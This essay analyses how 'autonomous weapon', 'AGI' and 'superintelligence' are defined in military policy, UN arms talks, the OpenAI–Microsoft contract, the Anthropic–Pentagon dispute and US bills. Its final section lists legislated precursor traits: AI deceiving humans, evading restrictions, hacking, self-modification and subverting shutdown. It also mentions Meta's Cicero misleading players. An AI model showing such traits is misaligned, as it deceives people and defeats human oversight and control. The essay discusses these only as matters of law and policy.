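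Britain once defined the term much more narrowly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and classed a machine that followed predefined rules as only "automated". The ministry could therefore say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, and that nobody was likely to have any for many years, if ever. According to Airforce Technology, a House of Lords committee concluded that Britain's ambiguous position limited its part in UN talks.

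The UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn that document, and the government now prefers not to define the term. Its later policy, which the campaign group Article 36 discusses in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In June 2025 a minister told the Commons that Britain would use networks of "crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems" (Hansard, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025), where "autonomous" is very unlikely to mean able to understand a commander's intent.

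China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes a ban on "unacceptable" weapons, which have all of these features:

- a payload that can kill;
- no human intervention or control during the whole task;
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started;
- killing regardless of conditions and targets;
- learning that expands the weapon's abilities beyond what people expect.

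Lawfare noted that China had published a similar list in April 2018, a few days before its delegation called for a ban. The fourth feature alone leaves little to prohibit, because the law of war already forbids attacks that don't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Few commanders would want a weapon with the third and fifth features anyway. China's *Working paper* (2025) supports further talks but offers no new definition.

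The Chinese paper also describes "acceptable" weapons, which people can suspend at any time. A missile that searches for warships, can't be recalled and doesn't learn belongs in neither group.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has used a broad definition since 2021. It covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Once someone switches the weapon on, it strikes when its sensors match something to a general target profile, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. A witness who gave the same definition to a UK Parliament committee said it covered air defences on warships and even, in a very rudimentary way, a mine. The Red Cross would prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict the rest.

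### Four weapons

The differences are clear in real weapons. A modern naval mine lies on the seabed and explodes when it senses a ship's noise or magnetic field. A missile-defence gun such as the American Phalanx finds and shoots at incoming missiles once a sailor switches it to automatic, though the sailor can stop it.

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, looks for enemy radars and dives on them. The last weapon is an AI-guided drone whose operator marks a tank just before jamming cuts the radio link. The drone may continue to that tank, or lose sight of it and select another.

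| Weapon | US directive | UK doctrine, 2017 | China's proposed ban | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Excluded by name | Automated | Not covered | Covered |
| Missile-defence gun | Autonomous, but usually exempt from senior review | Automated | Not covered | Covered |
| Harpy | Probably autonomous | Automated | Not covered | Covered |
| Drone that continues to the marked tank | Semi-autonomous | Automated | Not covered | Probably not covered |
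| Drone that chooses another tank | Autonomous | Probably automated | Not covered | Covered |

The British document was about aircraft, so its entry for the mine extends it beyond its original subject. The American exemption for the gun applies when an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship or base by shooting at objects rather than people.

China's proposed ban would cover none of the weapons in the table. An old contact mine comes closest, since it kills without supervision, can't be called off and can hit any ship, but it falls outside the ban because it doesn't learn. A state could sign the ban, take credit for it and keep all of these weapons. Britain could have renounced "autonomous" weapons in 2017 with much the same result.

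The American definition covers more weapons, perhaps because it leads to a review rather than a ban. When a definition leads to a ban, every government has a reason to exclude its own weapons. Even so, the United States excludes mines and exempts defensive guns, two kinds of weapon it has used for decades.

### After the radio link fails

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can select targets by itself, but whose crew always picks the target, fits both definitions. Its classification can therefore change when its crew's instructions change.

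The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring a review of any weapon with a mode intended for autonomous use, unless an exemption applies. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the defence company Anduril's Altius drones. They can carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Commanders need approval before they drop that step, but nobody outside the armed forces could easily tell if they had dropped it.

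The directive also lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single target. A model of tank doesn't qualify. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent against a formation that scouts had spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive.

A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could, after 20 minutes, be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. An officer who approved an attack on eight tanks in one field did not obviously approve an attack on any tank in that circle. The directive doesn't specify when a group stops being the one the operator chose. An update could set limits on time and distance.

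Even with a perfect definition, people would dispute whether a particular weapon met it, and wreckage is poor evidence of whether a person or software chose the target. A 2021 UN report described forces in Libya using the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating fighters with no data link between the drone and an operator. Some analysts called it fully autonomous, but its maker, STM, disputed that. Just Security cites reports that Russia's V2U drone can find, choose and attack targets alone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

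CSIS also argues that people read the American definition too narrowly, as if it covered only the part that explodes. Software on a server can combine sensor feeds, choose targets and assign them to ordinary drones. The directive covers only "weapon systems", which might leave that software out. But the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as weapons and the related equipment they need, so a lawyer could argue that the software is already included. Adding one sentence to the directive would settle whether it covers such software.

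The Pentagon had a chance to add one when President Trump ordered it on June 5, 2026, to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. It had apparently not published a new version by early December.

### Control or judgement

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A United Nations summary of the April 2018 session records four broad approaches to characterising these weapons. More recently, the chair of the expert group has kept a "rolling text", a draft that changes as delegates comment on it.

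Its working characterisation describes weapons combined with technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This is close to the American and Red Cross definitions. It would cover the Harpy and the missile-defence gun, and it doesn't require a machine to understand intent or be unstoppable. Whether it covers mines is arguable, because a magnetic trigger may not "identify" anything.

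Delegates have also argued about what people must do when they use such a weapon. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control". They usually mean that somebody understands the weapon, limits where and how long it operates, and can step in. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its directive. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

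A missile-defence gun shows why the Americans resist a strict reading of "control". Suppose a missile flying at 700 metres per second appears over the horizon, 20 kilometres from a ship. It will arrive in under 30 seconds, and a gun with a range of two kilometres has less than three seconds to hit it. If a sailor had to approve each burst, the gun would be useless. The sailor exercises judgement earlier, when deciding whether to switch the gun to automatic mode.

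The United States has also argued that a person can have control without exercising judgement, for instance by pressing a button every time the computer recommends a strike. That is a fair point, and it also applies to human review of hiring software. But requiring "appropriate" judgement sets no minimum, so a government can always say that it met the standard.

In practice, both sides can accept the gun, but they are more likely to disagree about the Harpy. An officer who sends one over an area known to contain a single enemy radar has used judgement, perhaps good judgement. Whether anyone keeps control depends on how long the Harpy flies, who else might switch on a radar during the flight, and whether the officer can call it back.

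Drafters have tried to combine the phrases. The British government supports "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, and the rolling text has referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Each side can sign such wording without changing its position.

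### The agreement of November 2026

The talks reached a deadline in November 2026, when the treaty's members met in Geneva for a review conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin that year, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed this. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the plan.

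On November 21, countries at the UN talks agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Two years is enough time to finish the text, since much of it is already drafted, but countries can still veto it.

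### Does a definition have to come first?

In its 2022 paper, China calls the definition "the key of negotiating any practical control measures". The argument has some force, because a government can't judge what it would give up under a ban until it knows which weapons the ban covers. The table shows how large the difference between definitions can be. A navy gives up nothing under one definition but might have to justify its ship defences in every round of talks under another.

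The history of cluster munitions suggests that states can agree to ban a weapon before they define it. In February 2007, 46 states committed to banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", before they had agreed which ones those were. Negotiators settled the definition in May 2008, together with the rest of the treaty. It excluded certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition could find a single target and destroy or disable itself. Negotiators used the definition to make the last compromises, which would have been difficult if they had fixed it at the start.

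That process worked partly because the United States, Russia and China stayed outside it. States that want rules on autonomous weapons could also negotiate without those three, but the rules would then mainly bind countries that already support them.

A treaty could also regulate attacks instead of weapons. If it required every attack to have a commander who knew the type of target, the area and the time limit, negotiators wouldn't have to decide whether a mine is autonomous. A ban on machines that choose people as targets would also avoid that question for most of the table, since all the weapons in it aim at ships, missiles, radars or vehicles. But a new target profile might switch a drone's software from trucks to people, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no change.

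Doubts about definitions can also weaken the case for a treaty. The British government has said that starting from a definition to ban certain systems "represents a threat to UK Defence interests". Computer Weekly reported that a defence minister told peers the main safeguard was human involvement throughout a system's life, rather than a definition or a document. Without a treaty, though, each government decides for itself how much involvement is enough.

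A characterisation like the one in the rolling text is probably enough to begin negotiations. A ban would need a more precise definition, because somebody would eventually have to decide whether a particular drone breaks the ban.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same words caused a contract dispute in 2026. The AI company Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

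Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that he thought current models were too unreliable to select and engage targets with no human in the loop, though he didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle. He also thought that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

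If both sides meant what they said, the limits would have had little practical effect in 2026, since Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons. But "lawful" and "not fully autonomous" are different limits. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its review, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy, but doing so would not have changed Anthropic's clause.

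The clause's scope was also unclear, because the directive has no category called "fully autonomous". A missile-defence gun is autonomous under the directive, but probably not fully autonomous, since a sailor can stop it. If Claude ranked targets on a server and an officer approved 60 strikes an hour, the clause probably wouldn't apply, because a human would still be in the loop, even with only a minute for each strike. The clause probably would apply if Claude sent the drones itself. If Claude only helped engineers write the software for a drone that later chose its own targets, lawyers could argue either way.

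"Mass surveillance" is no clearer. An agency could buy location records for two million phones from a data broker and use a model to identify who attended a protest. The agency might well call this a lawful use of purchased data, while Anthropic would presumably call it mass surveillance.

The courts have ruled on the designation rather than these words. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the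 full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The wording it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive requires only "appropriate" human judgement, so that clause may forbid very little, and the Pentagon could narrow it further by changing the directive.

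## "AGI" in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, OpenAI had a much larger contract with Microsoft, with terms that depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed about $13 billion. In return, it received rights to OpenAI's technology and, later, a share of its revenue. Some of those rights were to end once OpenAI built AGI.

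### From a mission statement to a licence

The definition began as part of a mission statement, when no money depended on its wording. The Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018 describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The following March, *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of the company's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, used "automated systems" instead. That wording is looser, since a factory robot that repeats one weld is automated but hardly autonomous.

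In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it uses the Charter's definition of AGI but changes the plural "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". Separate programs for coding, translation and reading X-rays might together satisfy the Charter, but they would satisfy the contract only if a court treated them as one system.

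OpenAI later said on its website that the board of its nonprofit parent would decide when the company had reached AGI, so the side that stood to gain from a declaration could make it. Some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Futurism, but Microsoft was far behind on AI in 2019 and accepted it.

### A test worth $100 billion

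The companies revised the agreement in 2023 without publishing the terms. In December 2024 The Information reported that, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired reported in 2025 that this test, known as "sufficient AGI", existed alongside the older one. OpenAI's board could still decide by itself to declare AGI in the Charter's sense, but Microsoft had to approve a declaration based on profits.

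Accountants can measure profits more easily than intelligence, but the reported test depended on the *ability* to generate them, so somebody would have had to forecast them. Profit is also a poor proxy for general intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and a highly intelligent system that its owner gave away might never qualify.

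The threshold may not have been fixed, either. A Microsoft board memo from January 2023, which came out at Musk's trial, put the company's target return at $92 billion. California Insider reports that this amount was to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2025, on top of inflation. If the AGI test followed what investors could claim, four such increases would have more than doubled Microsoft's part of the threshold, to about $191 billion (92 × 1.2⁴).

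### The expert panel and the final terms

Slashdot's *What is AGI?* relays press reports that by mid-2025 the two companies were renegotiating and OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI. The executives had discussed doing so by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". A coding agent could hardly outperform people at *most* valuable work, but OpenAI could still use the threat of a declaration in the negotiations.

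The terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October still let the company declare AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify it. Less now depended on whether AGI had been reached, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032 either way. Verification would end the revenue share and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though the research rights would expire in 2030 anyway. In the announcement, OpenAI did not disclose who would choose the experts or what definition of AGI they would apply.

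Microsoft still had a strong reason to want a late verification, because it received 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. At a hypothetical revenue of $60 billion a year, each year of delay would transfer $12 billion from OpenAI to Microsoft. But Microsoft had one reason to want an earlier declaration. Until OpenAI declared AGI, any models Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI had to stay within compute thresholds.

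On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the two companies issued a joint statement. In Microsoft's copy, they said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same". Outsiders could not tell whether the definition was the Charter's wording, the profit test or both.

Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison infers from the phrase about progress that the clause no longer applies. This inference is very probably right about the payments, though the full contract remains private.

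| Version | How the terms became known | Who decided | What depended on AGI | Who wanted it declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Published | Nobody named | OpenAI's mission, but no payments | Neither side, since there was no contract |
| Licence, 2019 | Announced in part; contract public in 2026 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence | OpenAI early, Microsoft never |
| Profit test, 2023 | Press reports | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval | Microsoft's access to later technology | OpenAI early, Microsoft late |
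| October 2025 | Announced | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue share, research rights, exclusivity | OpenAI early, Microsoft mostly late |
| February 2026 | Joint statement | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | Announced | Nobody, for payments | No payments | Neither side, as far as payments go |

### Which work, and better than whom

The leading models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They work for long stretches without help, but people usually choose the task and check the result. If OpenAI's board had applied the Charter's definition to these models, it would have been unclear whether they were "highly autonomous", just as it is unclear whether a drone is autonomous when a person launches it.

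The phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. A model might translate a manual better than a typical professional but worse than the best one. It is also unclear whether those humans may use AI. Programmers in 2026 normally do, and a model that easily beats an unaided programmer may not beat one who is using the same model.

The definition doesn't mention cost. A model that used $20,000 of computing to audit a small company slightly better than an accountant who charges $2,000 would count as outperforming the accountant, even though no sensible client would pay for it.

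The biggest difficulty is the word "most". Proving theorems is impressive, but very few people do it for a living, and software developers hold only about one American job in a hundred. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that jobs that can be done entirely from home make up 37 per cent of American employment and 46 per cent of wages. Even if AI outperformed people at all of those jobs, it would fall short of "most" by either measure.

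Counting tasks instead of whole jobs could change the answer. If a quarter of the work in all other jobs is planning, paperwork and similar tasks, and AI is better at that too, AI's share rises to 37 + (0.25 × 63), or about 53 per cent of work. By wages, it rises to 46 + (0.25 × 54), or about 60 per cent. The models of late 2026 don't yet outperform people at all that work, so a declaration would have been premature by any of these measures. But a board that counted tasks could honestly say it was getting close, without waiting for the much better robots it would need if it counted whole jobs.

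Measuring by wages also has the odd result that a system could meet the definition and then fail it a few years later because it had been widely used. If competition from AI halved the pay for the work it does best, that work's share of all wages would fall from about 60 per cent to 42 per cent.

### What contract law does with such a term

American courts refuse to enforce a promise if they can't tell what would break it or what remedy to give. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), an architect had promised an employee "a fair share" of his profits, and New York's highest court held that the phrase was too vague to enforce. Judges are reluctant to find a promise too vague, especially when both sides have acted on an agreement for years. They first look for the meaning of a disputed term in trade usage and in how the parties have behaved.

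The AGI clause was less vague than "a fair share". A program that only plays chess is plainly not AGI, but the term would plainly cover a system that ran most of the country's businesses better than people can. A court would probably have enforced the clause in a case that clear. In a doubtful case, the party claiming that AGI had been achieved would have had to prove it and might well have failed. If a court had found the clause too vague, it might have struck out only that clause, and Microsoft would then have kept its licence. That may help explain why its executives accepted a term they thought unenforceable.

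A contract can also let one party decide, as the 2019 agreement apparently did. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he obtained leases "satisfactory" to him. The landowner backed out, arguing that the developer had not really promised anything. California's Supreme Court held the contract binding because the developer had to judge the leases in good faith. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would conclude about something measurable, such as whether a machine works, but they usually require only honesty in matters of taste or judgement.

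Declaring AGI involves both measurement and judgement. One element of a bad-faith claim under California law is that the defendant "unfairly interfered" with the plaintiff's benefits under the contract (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*). If that law applied, Microsoft could have argued that OpenAI had done this. The argument would be strong if OpenAI declared AGI a week before a large payment while saying in its own emails that AGI was years away. It would be much weaker if the board had counted tasks, recorded its reasoning and believed the result.

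Companies use similar arrangements in ordinary business sales. Suppose a woman sells her bakery for $5 million, plus another $1 million if its sales exceed $8 million the next year. Lawyers call the second payment an earn-out. It lets a hopeful seller and a doubtful buyer agree on a price, but the buyer now runs the bakery and has a reason to miss the target. In *Airborne Health v. Squid Soap* (2009), Delaware judge Travis Laster wrote that an earn-out often "converts today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation over the outcome".

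The bakery contract might therefore name an independent accountant to settle the sales figure, an arrangement called expert determination. Suppose the buyer delays a $300,000 order from December to January, and sales for the year come to $7.8 million. The accountant can confirm the figure, and a court will normally accept it unless there was fraud or the accountant answered the wrong question. But the seller will probably have to go to court over whether the buyer delayed the order in bad faith, because that is a legal question.

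If the extra $1 million depended on the bakery becoming "the best in the county", an accountant would have no figure to check. The contract could still settle disputes without defining "best" by appointing three master bakers and making their vote binding, but the buyer and seller would fight hard over which bakers to appoint.

OpenAI and Microsoft's expert panel removed OpenAI's power to decide alone whether it had achieved AGI, and a binding vote by the panel could have spared a court from defining the term. But experts disagree about what AGI means, so the choice of panel members, and any instructions on whether to count the jobs or the tasks a system can do, could have determined the result in advance.

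### Musk asks a court to find AGI

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later left, sued it in early 2024. His first complaint alleged that GPT-4 was "an AGI algorithm" and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, according to The Decoder. He dropped that suit and filed another in federal court in August. In one count, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), he asked the court to declare the licence void or, failing that, to declare that GPT-4, two of its variants and OpenAI's other "next generation" models were AGI.

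Musk's claim had serious weaknesses. In his first complaint, he argued that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average person, but the Charter defines AGI by performance at work. On GAIA, a 2023 test of AI assistants on everyday research tasks, people scored 92 per cent and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15 per cent. Musk was also not a party to Microsoft's licence, and courts are usually reluctant to let outsiders enforce a contract.

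The suit put OpenAI in an awkward position, since the company had to deny that its models were AGI while keeping the right to declare AGI later. OpenAI also described the term more loosely in court than in its Charter. In an April 2025 filing, OpenAI (2025) called AGI artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". This description leaves out the Charter's references to autonomy and to most economically valuable work, so read literally it would include a chess program.

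Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the case into phases, and her May 2025 order on the first phase does not include the claim about AGI. When the trial began in April 2026, the central question was whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. She told the jurors that "this isn’t a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, according to The Information.

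The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The trial therefore did not decide whether GPT-4 was AGI, and an appeal about time limits is unlikely to do so.

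### Why the clause ended

One explanation is that the term was unworkable. The companies tried a verbal definition, a profit figure and an expert panel before they stopped tying payments to AGI. Nadella had belittled the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, as The Decoder notes. The April announcement also lists "greater predictability" as a benefit of the new terms.

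The other explanation is that the companies wanted a different deal. OpenAI needed more computing power and more customers than an exclusive partnership with Microsoft allowed. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted at a dispute over that arrangement but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The April terms let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft got payments that a declaration of AGI could not end early, stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, and kept a large stake, which had been about 27 per cent the previous October.

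The timing supports the second explanation. The Charter's words were just as vague in 2019, and the companies kept an AGI test for almost seven years. They reaffirmed the definition in February 2026 and dropped its link to payments two months later, as part of a wider exchange of rights. No public record shows that the panel ever met, so there is no public evidence that it failed in practice. The 2025 terms had already protected Microsoft's access to models after AGI, so the clause mattered much less.

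The vagueness still mattered, because more money depended on it as the models improved. In 2019 AGI seemed remote, and neither side lost much by leaving a hard question for later. By 2025 OpenAI could plausibly threaten to declare that it had reached AGI, and the uncertainty affected billions of dollars in revenue. Both companies then had good reason to replace the clause with terms that an accountant could check.

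The cap on payments may partly serve the clause's original purpose, which was to stop the benefits of an extraordinarily powerful system from flowing to one investor. The companies have not disclosed the size of the cap. If it were $100 billion, a 20 per cent share would reach it after $500 billion of revenue, and payments to Microsoft would then stop whether the revenue had come from AGI or from chatbot subscriptions.

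## "General intelligence" and "superintelligence" in legislation

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, as S. 5493, would make "superintelligence" a term of criminal law. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their agreement once arguing over "AGI" had become expensive, but people charged with a crime can't renegotiate the statute. The bill sets prison terms of up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

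The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't act, but its wording may still matter. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493.

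### What the introduced text changed

Sanders and Casar published a summary on September 3, almost three weeks before they introduced the bill. The summary's test was whether AI could "match or exceed" people across a "broad range" of domains or tasks. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published the same day, referred instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The introduced bill is closer to the announcement. Stan describes the bill's test as beating human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti also reports that a system must exceed human ability.

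Removing "match" separates superintelligence from AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that AGI would equal human reasoning, while superintelligence would surpass it. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could have cited his statement as evidence that Astra was illegal.

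The wording as introduced is still close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A company that announced it had built AGI in the Charter's sense could therefore be more or less admitting to a crime.

Like the Charter's wording, "exceeds" does not specify which people the system must outperform. A model that reads X-rays badly still does better than the average adult, but not than a radiologist.

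"Most" looks more precise than "broad range" because it means more than half, but somebody has to list the tasks first. Suppose an expert witness lists 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beats skilled people at 48 of them, including translation. That is less than half, so the model is legal. A second expert splits translation into ten language pairs, and the model beats skilled people at all ten. It now beats them at 57 of 109 tasks, or 52 per cent, and its developer could go to prison. Neither expert has been dishonest, because there is no natural unit for counting tasks.

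The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. Stan and Cappelletti don't mention that phrase in describing the introduced bill, but it is useful in a ban of this kind because without it a developer could keep a system just below the line and sell the last step separately. But "easily" depends on who is modifying the system and when. A laboratory with thousands of chips can easily put a model through another month of reinforcement learning, while a student who downloads the same model can't. And if someone publishes a cheap new training method in 2028, a model that was hard to improve in 2026 would become easy to improve, and therefore legally superintelligent, without anyone having changed it.

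A system also counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary gave overthrowing or "undermining" the US government as examples of disempowerment. "Undermining" is vague and might arguably cover a model that spreads lies about an election. Still, this part of the definition directly addresses the danger, and it doesn't depend on how many tasks are on a list. The ability would be hard to prove, though, because a laboratory can test whether a model finds flaws in software but can't have it try to overthrow a government. A court would have to infer the ability from lesser feats.

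### Other official definitions

Before S. 5493, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined superintelligence in S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises the definition, under which a system must be able to work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Both bills use the phrase "can easily be modified", so the sponsors of S. 5493 seem to have started from the earlier text and dropped two of its three conditions.

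Hawley and Blumenthal's bill doesn't ban superintelligence, so it has less need for a precise definition of the term. According to the text on congress.wiki, it would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day if they deployed advanced systems without taking part. Staff would study superintelligence and propose ways to deal with it, including nationalisation. The fines depend on a threshold for training compute, so nobody would have to prove in court that a system was superintelligent.

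The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a similarly harmless way. It requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to plan for AI more advanced than existing systems, including AGI, and members who disagree about what AGI means can study both definitions.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used a much more demanding definition. In its 2024 report, it recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI, which it defined as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

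| Text | Term | Compared with people | How many tasks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission report, 2024 | AGI | Better than the sharpest minds | All | Government should fund it |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Superintelligence | Matches or exceeds | Most, plus autonomy and self-modification | Government studies it |
| Sponsors' summary, September 3, 2026 | Superintelligence | Matches or exceeds | A broad range | Ban and prison |
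| S. 5493, as introduced | Superintelligence | Exceeds | Most | Ban and prison |

The commission's definition of AGI is harder to meet than either bill's definition of superintelligence. A model that beat professionals at 60 per cent of tasks could be banned as a superintelligence under S. 5493 yet fall far short of the commission's AGI. Official usage would therefore give a judge little help in finding the ordinary meaning of these words. President Trump loosened that usage further in the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, when he said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported.

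Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a British bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the American and British bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

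### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

Most of the practical effect of S. 5493 would come from its ban on precursors. Del Schlangen quotes the main provisions in Reason, a libertarian magazine. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any one of them.

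The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The sponsors' announcement also mentions subverting shutdown commands.

Some of these traits are common in harmless software. Cicero, a program Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, misled human opponents, as good players of the game do. An email filter that retrains itself each night on the messages its owner deletes modifies its own functions, at least in a loose sense.

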